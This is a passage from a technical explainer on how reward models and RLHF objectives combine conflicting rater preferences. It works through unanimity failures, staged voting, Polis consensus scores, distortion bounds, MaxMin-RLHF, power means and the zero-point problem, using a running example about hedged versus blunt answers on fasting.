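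Hollender and Kraiczy prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of at least two units and a limit on the size of the weights. The construction needs many more responses: 27 for two units, 1,683 for ten and about 1.5 billion for a thousand. Smaller counterexamples may exist, but we can infer little from the theorem about how often a large network's rewards would go against all its raters on a real dataset. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

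Adding features has the drawback, described earlier, of exposing more of the raters' cycles. Dong and colleagues give an example in which three responses have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Two-thirds majorities prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. A model that uses only the first feature can't distinguish the first response from the third, so it has to score them equally, despite the two-thirds majority for the third. But the cycle disappears, because those two responses combined win exactly half their comparisons with the second. A model that uses both features can distinguish all three responses, but no scores fit the majorities, because each response would have to score log 2 (about 0.69) higher than the next all the way round the cycle.

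Training the features together with the reward may not find the right level of detail. Dong and colleagues analyse repeated rounds of such training, in which each new reward also shifts the language model towards higher-scoring responses, and find no guarantee that the process reduces either source of error. It can settle only when every response still in use has the same reward, which gives developers no information about what raters prefer.

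### When better-spread comparisons restore unanimity

Developers can also change the data. In a linear model, the difference between two responses' features is a vector, and its direction alone determines which raters prefer which response. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that linear rewards respect unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions evenly, all the difference vectors have the same length, and at least two raters' weights differ by more than scale. The result holds for the Bradley-Terry loss and any other loss that is convex, bounded below, differentiable and never decreasing as the preferred response falls further behind, with a positive slope at a tie.

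The proof relies on symmetry. With evenly spread data, a rater's share of the loss depends only on the length of θ and on the angle between θ and that rater's own weights, and a smaller angle means a smaller loss. Suppose every rater favours some direction, but θ ranks it the opposite way. Turning θ towards that direction, without changing its length, can reduce its angle to every rater's weights at once. This would lower the total loss, so θ can't have been the best fit. The guarantee covers every possible pair, including responses that no rater has seen.

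Both conditions on the data matter. Unanimity can fail if arrows in some directions are longer than in others, even when the directions are evenly spread. Developers can correct the lengths by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. Covering all directions is harder because a typical feature set has hundreds of dimensions, and a language model's responses are unlikely to spread evenly over them. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest reweighting the comparisons or collecting more, and leave open how many would be enough.

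Evenly spread data also doesn't make the fit follow majorities. If six raters share one set of weights and four share another, θ must point in the same direction as the six raters' weights to follow the majority on every pair. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that fitting a strictly convex loss can't always achieve this, so Dong and colleagues are mistaken when they credit Hollender and Kraiczy with enforcing majority consistency by reweighting the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that developers should want majority consistency, because θ would have to jump from one group's weights to the other's whenever the majority changed. A compromise between the two sets of weights avoids the jump, but it lets the four raters prevail on some pairs.

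### Imposing unanimity directly

Ge and colleagues proposed a method that satisfies unanimity and also follows the majority on every pair whenever those majorities form a ranking. It fills the ranking from the top, trying responses in order of how many others they beat by majority. A response gets the next place only if some linear reward can put it there while respecting every unanimous preference. The method requires information about which majorities are unanimous, because Ge and colleagues also proved that no linear method can guarantee unanimity using only the majority winner of each pair.

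Nasipuri and colleagues point out two limitations of the method. With m responses, it may have to solve on the order of m² optimisation problems, which means millions for 2,000 responses. It also returns nothing unless at least one linear reward respects every unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues ensure that such a reward exists by assuming that each rater's own ranking comes from a linear reward. Developers can't check this assumption without collecting complete rankings.

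The alternative that Nasipuri and colleagues propose adds an adjustment ε(y), which they call slack, to each response's linear reward:

r(y) = ⟨θ, φ(y)⟩ + ε(y)

They choose the weights and adjustments that minimize the total size of the adjustments. The preferred response must lead by at least η on every unanimous pair and every majority pair, except for some non-unanimous majorities that they drop to break cycles. They also keep each weight between −1 and 1, because larger weights could make the adjustments look negligible. For example, if three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can't rank the middle one first, but adding an adjustment of 1.001 to its reward does so when the weight is 1.

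This is a single optimisation problem, and it always has a solution. The total adjustment needed is at most η · m²/4, and some datasets need at least about half that. But adjustments exist only for responses in the data, so a new response gets only its linear reward, for which the guarantee doesn't hold. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a second version with an extra penalty whenever the linear part alone falls short of the margin.

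They tested both versions on data from the Habermas Machine project, in which groups of five people each ranked four statements written by a language model. Each trial used 500 questions, 2,000 statements and 768 features. The table shows the percentage of pairs that the linear part alone got wrong.

| Method | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs | All enforced pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley-Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
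| Smallest adjustments | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| Adjustments with extra penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

The ordinary fit overruled all five people on about one unanimous pair in 45, so the failure isn't confined to artificial examples. The version with the extra penalty reduced total violations by 16.12 percentage points, or about 92%. However, Nasipuri and colleagues measured this on the same pairs they used for fitting. People ranked statements only within groups of four, so each trial had at most 1,500 independent feature differences to fit with 768 weights. The reduction may be much smaller for new statements. The comparison also favours the new methods, because they directly target the pairs the table counts, whereas Bradley-Terry fits the size of each split.

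## What changes if raters come in groups or see different prompts?

So far, the ten fasting raters have formed one pool and judged the same responses. Developers who divide raters into groups, or send them different prompts, can create or remove a minority's blocking power even if no rater changes their mind. Some rules are designed to do this to protect groups from being outvoted. But those rules require data on which raters belong together or how strongly they feel, which a dataset with one anonymous comparison per rater doesn't include.

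### Votes in stages

Suppose a developer hires nine raters through three firms, three from each. Each firm reports the majority verdict of its raters, and the developer follows the majority of the firms. Five raters prefer a blunt answer, A, and four prefer a hedged answer, B. If two of the four work for one firm and two for another, B wins both of those firms 2–1. A wins only the third firm, 3–0, so the developer chooses B even though most raters prefer A.

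Four raters placed this way are a decisive group, meaning that if all four prefer one response to another, that response ranks higher whatever the other five think. Neither a majority vote of all nine raters nor the Bradley-Terry fit ever gives four raters that much power.

More stages further lower the share of raters needed to win. With 27 raters, the developer could take majorities in nine teams of three, then in three groups of three teams, then among the groups. Eight of the 27 raters are then enough to win, if they form majorities in two teams in each of two groups.

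| Stages | Raters | Enough to win, if well placed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| 3 | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| 4 | 81 | 16 | 20% |

In teams of three, a majority is two thirds, so each stage multiplies the share of raters needed by two thirds. In larger teams a majority can be just over half, so two stages can need just over a quarter of the raters and three stages just over an eighth.

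These shares assume the best possible placement for the minority. If the developer assigns the nine raters to firms at random, the four in the minority win two firms only 21% of the time. When the pool is large, random teams weaken a minority. A bloc with 40% of the raters wins 35% of random teams of three, 28% of random groups of three such teams, and 20% at the next stage. Voting in stages helps a minority only when its opponents are concentrated in a few teams, which could happen by accident if each firm recruits in a different country.

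The minority's advantage comes from discarding the size of each majority. If the firms report shares instead of winners, B gets two thirds, two thirds and zero. These average to four ninths, which is B's true share of the pool. If the firms differed in size, a plain average would give each rater in a small firm more weight than each rater in a large one.

### Who judges which prompts

Many developers collect a few judgments per item and keep the majority's verdict. If three random raters from a large pool judge each item, a bloc with share s of the pool has at least two of the three seats on this share of items:

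3s²(1 − s) + s³ = 3s² − 2s³

The first term covers panels with two members of the bloc and the second covers panels with three.

| Bloc's share of the pool | Items it decides, three raters each | Items it decides, five raters each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% |

A reward model pools labels across similar prompts, so it is fit to these percentages rather than to the bloc's real share. Suppose 40% of a large pool rank the responses as the four fasting raters do and the rest rank them as the six do. With one rater per item, the Borda scores are 0.70 for B and 0.60 for A. With three, B still leads, by 0.676 to 0.648. With five, A leads by 0.683 to 0.659. Moving from three raters to five, which a developer might do only to reduce noise, therefore removes the minority's power to block A.

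Random assignment keeps these numbers low. Suppose the four dissenters are nurses and the developer sends them every health prompt. The recorded judgments about fasting are then unanimous, with B over C over A, and don't show that six other raters would have put A first. A bloc that decides a tenth of the items under random assignment decides every item on a topic that it alone labels. If health makes up 2% of the prompts, this would barely affect statistics for the whole dataset.

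Giving blocs separate topics avoids the conflict that opposing vetoes cause on a single pair, because each topic has its own responses. It can also be right when raters supply evidence and the nurses know more. However, the topics share one set of parameters, so the nurses' caution may spread to questions about exercise or diet that they never saw. Blocs can also gain weight because some raters supply many more labels than others.

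The ranking can also depend on which responses are compared. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, tested this on 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, treating the answer options as responses. They estimated how much each political group valued each option and then changed how often each option appeared in comparisons. This could change the Borda ranking on 306 questions and the top option on 136. In half of the cases, moving less than 23% of the comparisons to other options was enough. On a question about buying an electric car, when all options were sampled equally, the top option was one that no political group ranked higher than second.

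### Rules that need approval from every group

Some methods are designed to reward support across groups. Polis, an open-source platform for collecting opinions, asks participants to agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements that other participants wrote. Its software clusters people who vote alike, and its measure of "group-informed consensus" multiplies the groups' approval rates:

consensus(y) = Π (approvals in g + 1) / (votes in g + 2), multiplying over all groups g

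The added 1 and 2 pull each rate towards one half, so a few votes can't produce a rate of exactly 0 or 1.

In the fasting example, suppose the six raters approve A and B, the four approve B and C, and the software recognises them as two groups.

| Response | Approval among the six | Approval among the four | Plain product | Polis's product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.15 |
| B | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.73 |
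| C | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0.10 |

Each group blocks a response that the other approves. The four keep A, the favourite of the six, from coming first, and the six do the same to C, the second choice of the four. A plain count of approvals would also put B first, with 10 to A's 6. If only one of the six approved B, the two methods would differ. A would win the count by 6 to 5, but B would still have the higher Polis product, at 0.21 to A's 0.15.

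The four get this result only if some of the six approve B. If none of them does, every plain product is zero, and Polis's adjustment puts A first, by 0.15 to 0.10, because it leaves a larger group's rates closer to 0 and 1. The six could therefore get their favourite by hiding their approval of the compromise. The result also depends on how the software clusters raters. One dissenter among ten lowers a group's approval rate from 100% to 90%, but if the software treats that person as a separate group, the new group's approval rate is zero.

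Anthropic used this measure in a project with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024). About a thousand Americans voted on statements about how an AI system should behave. Polis found two opinion groups, and the team built a "constitution" from statements with high consensus across both. A model then used this constitution to judge responses in place of human raters.

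Halpern and colleagues observe that writing a constitution also combines people's preferences, but over principles rather than responses. A group can therefore keep a principle that favours blunt answers out of the constitution, but the model may still prefer A because it applies another principle, such as honesty, in a way the group didn't expect.

Community Notes, the system that lets users of X add context to posts, looks for cross-group support without sorting people into groups. Contributors rate whether a note is helpful, and the core algorithm fits this equation to the ratings:

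rating of note n by rater u ≈ μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

μ is the overall average, and i_u adjusts for how generous or harsh each rater is. The product f_u · f_n captures agreement between the rater's position and the note's slant. i_n is the part of the note's support that shared positions don't explain, and a note needs a high i_n to appear publicly. The fit penalises large values of i_n more than large values of f, so one-sided support tends to be captured by f_u · f_n rather than i_n.

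A simplified version of the model for the fasting responses places the six raters at position +1 and the four at −1, omits μ and i_u, and counts approval as 1 and its absence as 0. For A, i + f must equal 1 and i − f must equal 0, so i and f are both 0.5. C also gets an i of 0.5, with an f of −0.5, although fewer people approve it, and B gets an i of 1. Either side can therefore keep a response below B by not approving it, however few raters that side has. In the real system, the algorithm estimates the positions from the ratings, so the size of each side still has some effect. A minority whose objections are unrelated to the main division among raters doesn't get this protection, because the model has no position to represent its dispute.

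Li, De and colleagues proposed in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) that language models could learn to write notes from this kind of community feedback. A reward based on these scores would teach the model to avoid notes that only one side finds helpful. It would also have the same limits as the scores, including their dependence on whichever main division the algorithm found.

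### What one comparison per rater can't reveal

Polis and Community Notes can find groups because the same person votes on many items. In preference datasets, each rater may supply as little as one comparison, anonymously. Suppose such a dataset shows A beating B by 60% to 40% and A beating C by the same margin. The votes could come from two groups with fixed preferences, as in the fasting example, or from one population of raters who each pick A 60% of the time.

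Asking each person both questions distinguishes two camps of raters from raters who choose independently. With two camps, 60% of raters choose A twice, 40% reject it twice, and nobody gives a mixed answer. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of choosing A on each question, 36% choose A twice, 16% reject it twice, and 48% give mixed answers. The totals for each question are the same in both cases, so detecting the camps requires linking each person's answers.

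Halpern and colleagues report two general results of this kind, by Chidambaram and colleagues and by Luise Ge and colleagues, for raters whose rewards are weighted sums of features. A single comparison per rater can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing views. Under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover how common each type of rater is, and developers can then choose how to balance the types. Halpern and colleagues also describe a result in which asking raters to pick the best of three responses gives nearly complete identification, again under structural conditions. The time people take to answer can also carry information about how strongly they feel.

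*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) compares anonymous forced choices with asking the same rater repeatedly and with letting raters abstain. Repetition helps separate stable disagreement from chance, and letting raters abstain can identify those whom a forced choice would record as taking a side. The paper proves that forced choices alone can't support some decisions that depend on what the disagreement means. It doesn't treat all stable disagreement as a difference in values that developers should respect, or every abstention as a sign that two responses are incomparable.

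A protective rule has a further problem when raters only compare responses, because comparisons determine the gaps between a group's rewards but not their zero point. Suppose the six value A at 2 and B at 1, while the four value A at 0 and B at 1. Worst-group training maximises the lower of the two groups' rewards, which is 0 for A and 1 for B, so it picks B. If we add 5 to both of the four's rewards, they would still make the same choices, but the lower reward would be 2 for A and 1 for B, so the rule would pick A.

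Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, the only way to merge the types' rewards without this ambiguity is a weighted sum, possibly plus a constant. This rules out both multiplying the rewards and taking the lowest. Approval votes in Polis avoid the ambiguity because each participant draws a line between acceptable and unacceptable, though people may draw it in different places.

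Even the average reward is out of reach if the comparisons are anonymous. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the ranking by average reward whenever there are at least two types of rater and two responses. Their first remedy links two labels from the same person. Write Δ for the reward gap between two responses, which varies with the type of rater. The share of raters who prefer the first response is then approximately

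σ(mean of Δ) + ½ · σ″(mean of Δ) · variance of Δ

where σ″ measures how the S-curve bends. The ordinary fit ignores the second term and so treats disagreement as if everyone had the average gap. Linked labels let developers estimate the variance and restore the term. In a simulation with three types of rater, the standard method favoured a middle response, while the corrected one favoured the two outer responses, which had the highest average reward.

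Their second remedy is to ask every type about every item and keep only the unanimous verdicts. Suppose two equally common types have gaps of 2 and −1. Both choose the first response 23.7% of the time and both choose the second 8.7% of the time. The ratio of these two rates is 2.72, or e¹, where the exponent is the sum of the two gaps. Unanimous verdicts are therefore enough to recover the average gap, even though they leave out every disagreement.

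This leaves fewer items to train on as the number of types grows, because unanimity becomes rare. Yet Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types and Bradley-Terry choices, a loss that trains the language model directly on comparisons can reliably find the best policy only if it discards every disputed item. Each type can thus remove an item from training by dissenting, but dissenting does not let it decide which response wins.

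Shirali and colleagues tried this loss on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The reward model's agreement with the true average rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. They redrew the simulated labels until all three types agreed, but anyone using real raters would have to pay for the discarded labels too. They also suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging them, which uses all the labels but requires knowing each rater's type.

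### How much can the missing information cost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put a number on the loss. They proved the bounds mentioned earlier on distortion, the worst-case factor by which a method falls short of the best average value. As before, η measures how reliably raters' choices follow their private values. With one comparison per rater and many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

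(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

which is about 1.08 when η is 1 and about 5 when η is 10.

The proof uses a small minority with a strong preference and a majority that is nearly indifferent. Suppose η = 10 and 4.8% of raters value one response at 1 and the rest at 0, while everyone else values that response at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The minority almost always chooses its favourite, while each member of the majority rejects it only 52.5% of the time. These effects cancel, so every pair splits 50–50. The minority's favourite has an average value of about 0.048, five times that of any other response, but nothing in the data identifies it. A method that protected strong minority preferences would have to find this response, but could only guess which one it is.

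Two comparisons per rater could reveal the minority, since its members choose the same response repeatedly. Gölz and colleagues extend the lower bound to two or more comparisons only for methods that give limited probability to a Condorcet loser, a response that loses to every other by majority. The Borda rule and maximal lotteries are both such methods, so collecting several comparisons from each rater doesn't improve their worst case.

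The proof that Nash learning achieves the best possible bound takes a few lines. For any values u and v between 0 and 1,

2σ(η(u − v)) − 1 ≤ 2η(L · u − ℓ · v), with L = 1/4 and ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η

L is the slope of the S-curve at zero, and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and η. Let u be a rater's value for a response from the Nash-trained model and v the rater's value for a response from the best policy. Averaged over raters and responses, the left side is the Nash-trained model's winning margin against the best policy. That margin can't be negative, because no policy beats the Nash solution. So L times the Nash-trained model's average value is at least ℓ times the best policy's average value, which gives the bound of L/ℓ above.

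Bradley-Terry rewards can do far worse when a drift limit keeps the language model close to its starting point. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses, X, Y and Z. Most raters value Z at 1, X slightly and Y not at all, while a tiny minority values only Y. Z appears in so many comparisons that the rewards of X and Y depend almost entirely on how often each beats Z.

With η = 10 and X worth 0.1 to the majority, one minority rater in 5,000 is enough to effectively block X among the responses the model can realistically give. Y beats Z in about 2.5 comparisons out of 10,000 and X beats Z in about 2.2, so Y gets a higher reward than X, although X's average value is 500 times as high as Y's. Z has the highest reward of all, but the starting model almost never produces it and the drift limit keeps it rare, so training moves the model from X to Y.

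The case is extreme because Z must appear about 22,000 times as often as X or Y in the comparisons. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly the standard method can do when the compared responses come from the starting model.

### Giving each group its own response

These conflicts arise because everyone receives the same policy. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) let responses vary with what the system knows about a user. If half the users value only one response and the other half value only another, any single policy gives users an average value of 1/2, while giving each group its favourite raises the average to 1.

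A user may be a nurse, a parent and a Texan but can receive only one response, so running Nash learning separately in each group works only if the groups don't overlap. Splitting users by every combination of K groups could create 2^K separate learning problems with little data in each. Brodkey and colleagues instead keep a lottery over responses for each group, mix the lotteries of each user's groups, and update them from that user's single comparison.

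As data accumulate, every group's distortion, measured against the best single policy for that group, reaches the same bound that Nash learning achieves for the whole population. The number of raters needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share. If the smallest group has 1% of the raters, the pool must be about ten times as large as if it has 10%. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite that the drift limit permits, the group's distortion approaches 1, meaning almost no loss. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group's average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

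This doesn't contradict the earlier lower bound, because developers must name the groups in advance and know each user's membership during both training and use. If membership gives no information about preferences, Brodkey and colleagues prove that the worst case is no better than before.

Separate responses also fail to settle some disputes. The coffee drinkers care about their own cups, but the four fasting raters object to A because a bare yes could hurt someone else. They would still object if they got B and the six got A. Shirali and colleagues similarly say that a single policy may be preferable where shared standards of truth or safety matter more than individual preference.

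## Which training objectives give the worst-off group a veto?

When everyone must get the same response, developers can still protect a small group by training on the reward of whichever group fares worst. This lets one rater block a response that nine others rank first. Suppose they fit one reward model to the nine raters in the fasting variant and another to the one dissenter, with these results.

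| Response | Reward for the nine | Reward for the one | Average over all ten | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the blunt answer | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| B, the hedged answer | 0.6 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| C, the refusal | 0 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 |

Maximizing the average selects A, and maximizing the minimum selects B. The last column doesn't depend on group size, so the dissenter would still block A if nine million raters preferred it.

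When the objective is the minimum of the groups' values, a group blocks any response it values less than the level some other response guarantees to every group. Here B guarantees 0.6, so either side can block anything it values below 0.6. But a group has no pairwise veto, meaning it can't always stop a response from ranking above one it prefers. If the dissenter gave A 0.1 instead of 0, A would rank above the refusal, even though the dissenter would still prefer the refusal.

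### Between the average and the minimum

The average and the minimum are two ends of one family of rules, called power means:

M(y) = ( Σ w_g · r_g(y)^p )^(1/p), summing over all groups g

Here r_g(y) is group g's reward for response y, which must not be negative, and w_g is the group's share of the raters. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) studies these rules for p no greater than 1 and treats p as the degree of fairness. Setting p to 1 gives the average. As p approaches 0, the rule becomes a weighted product, with each group's reward raised to the power w_g. As p goes to minus infinity, the rule becomes the minimum.

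| Rule | p | A, if the one gives it 0 | A, if the one gives it 0.1 | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Weighted product | 0 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

When p is 0 or lower, a reward of exactly zero from any group makes the whole score zero, so the dissenter can block an option with a zero under the product just as under the minimum. If the dissenter instead gives A 0.1, the product picks A, while the minimum still picks B. The choice then switches from A to B as p falls below about −0.67.

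For negative p, if a group with share w values a response at v, the response's score cannot exceed v · w^(1/p). This cap depends less on the group's size as p decreases. For a group with a tenth of the raters, the cap is 10 times v when p is −1, 1.26 times v when p is −10, and v itself under the minimum.

Xiong and Singh report that nearly all earlier work on combining several rewards used a weighted average. This simplifies computation because developers who have already trained one language model per group can get the best model for the average reward by multiplying those models' response probabilities, each raised to the power of that group's weight. No such formula exists for other values of p. Xiong and Singh's method instead solves a series of weighted-average problems, changing the weights each time to move the groups' rewards closer to a target region.

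### How MaxMin-RLHF works

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turned the minimum into a full training procedure:

1. Choose how many groups to look for and start with one reward model for each.
2. Assign each rater to the group whose reward model makes that rater's recorded choices most probable.
3. Refit each reward model to its own group's choices with the Bradley-Terry loss, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.
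4. Compute each group's average reward for the language model's current responses and find the lowest.
5. Train the language model briefly to raise that group's reward, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model, then return to step 4.

Steps 2 and 3 are a version of the expectation-maximisation algorithm, a standard way to estimate groups that the data don't label. They require a dataset that links each rater's choices, which many preference datasets don't do. The last two steps aim to maximise

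min over g of E[ r_g(x, y) ] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_base)

λ, which takes the place of 1/β in the earlier formula, sets the strength of the drift penalty, so a larger λ keeps the model closer to its starting point. This objective averages each group's reward first and then takes the lowest average, so it gives a group less blocking power than taking the minimum for each response. Without the drift penalty, the best policy for the fasting prompt gives A 29% of the time and B 71%, so the dissenter makes A rarer but doesn't eliminate it. Each side then averages 0.71, which is better for the worse-off side than the 0.6 from always giving B.

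The average also covers all prompts, so if the dissenter does better than the nine on other topics, the nine are the worst-off group, and training may favour A on the fasting prompt. Developers who want to protect a group on every prompt would have to take the minimum separately for each response.

Chakraborty and colleagues motivate MaxMin-RLHF with what they call an impossibility result. They prove a lower bound on how much worse a language model trained on a single pooled reward serves a particular group than a model trained for that group. The bound rises as the group's share shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive. But when groups want incompatible responses, any single policy, including the one MaxMin-RLHF produces, must leave at least one group short of its ideal.

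### What the experiments tested

The first experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write film reviews, with preferences supplied by simulated raters. The 80% majority wanted positive reviews and the 20% minority wanted short ones. Training on one pooled reward produced reviews that were positive but not short, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both. MaxMin-RLHF can therefore pick up a preference that pooling loses. The experiment doesn't test whether one group can block an outcome that another wants, because neither group cared about the other's criterion and a short, positive review satisfied everyone.

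The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and used GPT-4 to simulate the raters. Chakraborty and colleagues mixed 60 training users from two groups with different preferences, and the algorithm sorted all of them correctly after four rounds. They also trained single reward models on data with increasingly unequal groups. The table gives results for one of three pairs of groups, with GPT-4 judging the win rates against the original Tulu2-7B.

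| Training | Reward accuracy, larger group | Reward accuracy, smaller group | Win rate, larger group | Win rate, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| One reward, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| One reward, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

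At 10:1, the pooled reward model's rankings went against the smaller group's preferences more often than they matched them. The win rates come from only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little. But in the other two pairs of groups, the smaller group's win rate was also higher under MaxMin-RLHF (56.0% and 55.6%) than under a single reward at 10:1 (46.0% and 45.0%).

Chakraborty and colleagues say that users were evenly split in the data they used to infer the groups. The closest comparison for MaxMin-RLHF is therefore the 1:1 row, where its advantage is smaller. The experiment doesn't show that the method would work for a group that makes up one in eleven users.

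### Estimating a small group's reward

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes and found that MaxMin-RLHF served both groups about equally well only once the minority reached about 20%. MaxMin-RLHF fits each group's reward model only to that group's labels, so a group of 1% supplies very little data. Although the objective ignores group size, the accuracy of the reward estimates it relies on depends on it. If a group's estimate is wrong, training protects preferences that the group doesn't hold.

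Their alternative assumes that the groups have some values in common. It learns a set of shared traits from everyone's labels and gives each group its own mixture of them:

r_g(x, y) = ⟨φ(x, y), B·w_g⟩

The features φ come from a language model, each column of the matrix B represents a trait, and w_g lists group g's weights on the traits. The training objective is still the lowest group reward, with a deduction for uncertainty.

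Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on reviews and on school maths problems. In the review task, the majority wanted brevity, while the minority gave 70% weight to positive sentiment and 30% to brevity. In the maths task, both groups gave 20% weight to a correct answer. The majority gave the other 80% to brevity, and the minority to step-by-step explanation. The table shows the minority's average score.

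| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Maths, MaxMin | Maths, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Training on the true rewards gave the minority 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on maths, so estimation error considerably lowered both methods' scores. Sharing traits helped most when the minority was small, but MaxMin-RLHF did better on maths when the minority's share was 15% or 20%. MaxMin-RLHF's maths scores rose and fell irregularly as the minority grew, which suggests that separate training runs vary by more than the reported error bars of about 0.003.

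The tasks suit the new method because the researchers gave the groups a shared trait and told both methods who belonged to which group. The method would help a group less if its objection had nothing in common with other people's preferences. Mukherjee and colleagues also prove an error bound that depends on the size of the whole dataset rather than the group's share of it. The bound can't hold for a group with almost no labels, since the group's weights w_g can be estimated only from its own labels.

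### The zero-point objection

The main objection to taking a minimum, raised earlier, is that comparisons don't fix a group's zero point. Suppose we subtract 1 from the nine raters' rewards, making them 0 for A, −0.4 for B and −1 for C. The predicted choices stay the same, so no comparison could reveal the change. But the lower of the two groups' rewards is now 0 for A and −0.4 for B, so the minimum picks A and the dissenter loses their blocking power.

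The average doesn't have this problem. Subtracting 1 from the nine raters' rewards lowers every response's average by 0.9, so the order stays the same. The average is a weighted sum, and Shirali and colleagues showed that only weighted sums avoid the ambiguity.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, study another family of rules that runs from the average to the minimum. For N raters it is

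(1/α) · log( (1/N) · Σ exp(α · rᵢ(y)) )

This rule becomes the average as α approaches 0 and the minimum as α goes to minus infinity. Unlike power means, it works with negative rewards, and adding the same constant to everyone's rewards doesn't affect the choice. But adding a constant c to only one rater's rewards multiplies that rater's term in the sum by exp(α·c), which acts like changing that rater's weight. The raters' rewards therefore still need a common zero point.

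The ambiguity also affects a theoretical claim by Mukherjee and colleagues that the worst-off group is always the one whose ideal policy spreads its probability most evenly over responses. The claim can't be true for all reward functions, because adding a constant to a group's rewards can change which group has the lowest reward without changing any group's ideal policy. Their estimate of how much data developers need to identify the worst-off group relies on this claim.

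### Can normalisation fix the zero?

Defenders of the minimum can reply that developers should first put all groups' rewards on a common scale, for example by giving each group's least favourite response 0 and its favourite 1. The fasting rewards already have this form, and subtracting 1 from one group's rewards before rescaling would make no difference, so B wins under the minimum.

Park and colleagues discuss a related rule, Nash bargaining, which subtracts each person's lowest reward from their reward for each response, then multiplies the results across people. If we apply it to the two groups and weight them by size, each group's last choice scores zero, however many raters like it. Each group can therefore block its last choice, as long as some other response scores above zero.

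But a group's last choice depends on what else is on the list. Suppose the developers add a string of gibberish that both groups value at −1. After rescaling, the dissenter's score for A rises from 0 to 0.5. A's weighted product, which was 0, is now 0.93, so A beats B, which scores 0.82. The minimum still picks B, by 0.8 to 0.5. Adding a response that nobody wants can therefore remove the dissenter's power to block A under the weighted product but not under the minimum.

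Xiong and Singh use a different anchor, requiring each reward to have the same average over the responses of a known base model. Suppose that average is 0. If the base model gives A, B and C equally often, the lower reward is 0.07 for B and −0.5 for A, so B wins. If it gives A 80% of the time and the others 10% each, the lower reward is −0.15 for A and −0.26 for B, so A wins. The second base model already serves the dissenter badly, so A is only 0.15 below the dissenter's average, while B is 0.26 below the average for the nine.

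This anchor suits developers who regard the base model's behaviour as a fair starting point, but it works badly when a group is indifferent between all responses. That group's reward stays at the common average whatever the model does, so the lowest reward can never rise above that average. If training also starts from the base model, the best policy is to leave the model unchanged, and a group with nothing at stake would block every improvement for everyone else.

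Normalisation therefore makes the result well defined, but choosing a method means choosing what counts as doing badly. Developers could get better evidence by also asking raters which responses are unacceptable, much as Polis does with its approval votes.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

Another way round the zero-point problem is to compare groups by how badly the model predicts their choices. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise

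max over g of L_g(π)

where L_g is the average loss on group g's comparisons, using direct preference optimization or a similar method. The loss depends only on gaps between responses, so a group's zero point has no effect. During training, the algorithm gives more weight to groups that have accumulated higher losses and corrects for the number of examples from each group.

In the nine-and-one variant, the two groups have opposite views of A against B and of A against C, but they agree on B against C. Minimising the larger of the two groups' losses gives the same shared scores as a Bradley-Terry fit in which each group supplies half the comparisons. B then leads A by about 0.75, and A leads C by the same amount. The dissenter has as much weight as the other nine together, and this half share is well above the one third needed to block A among three responses.

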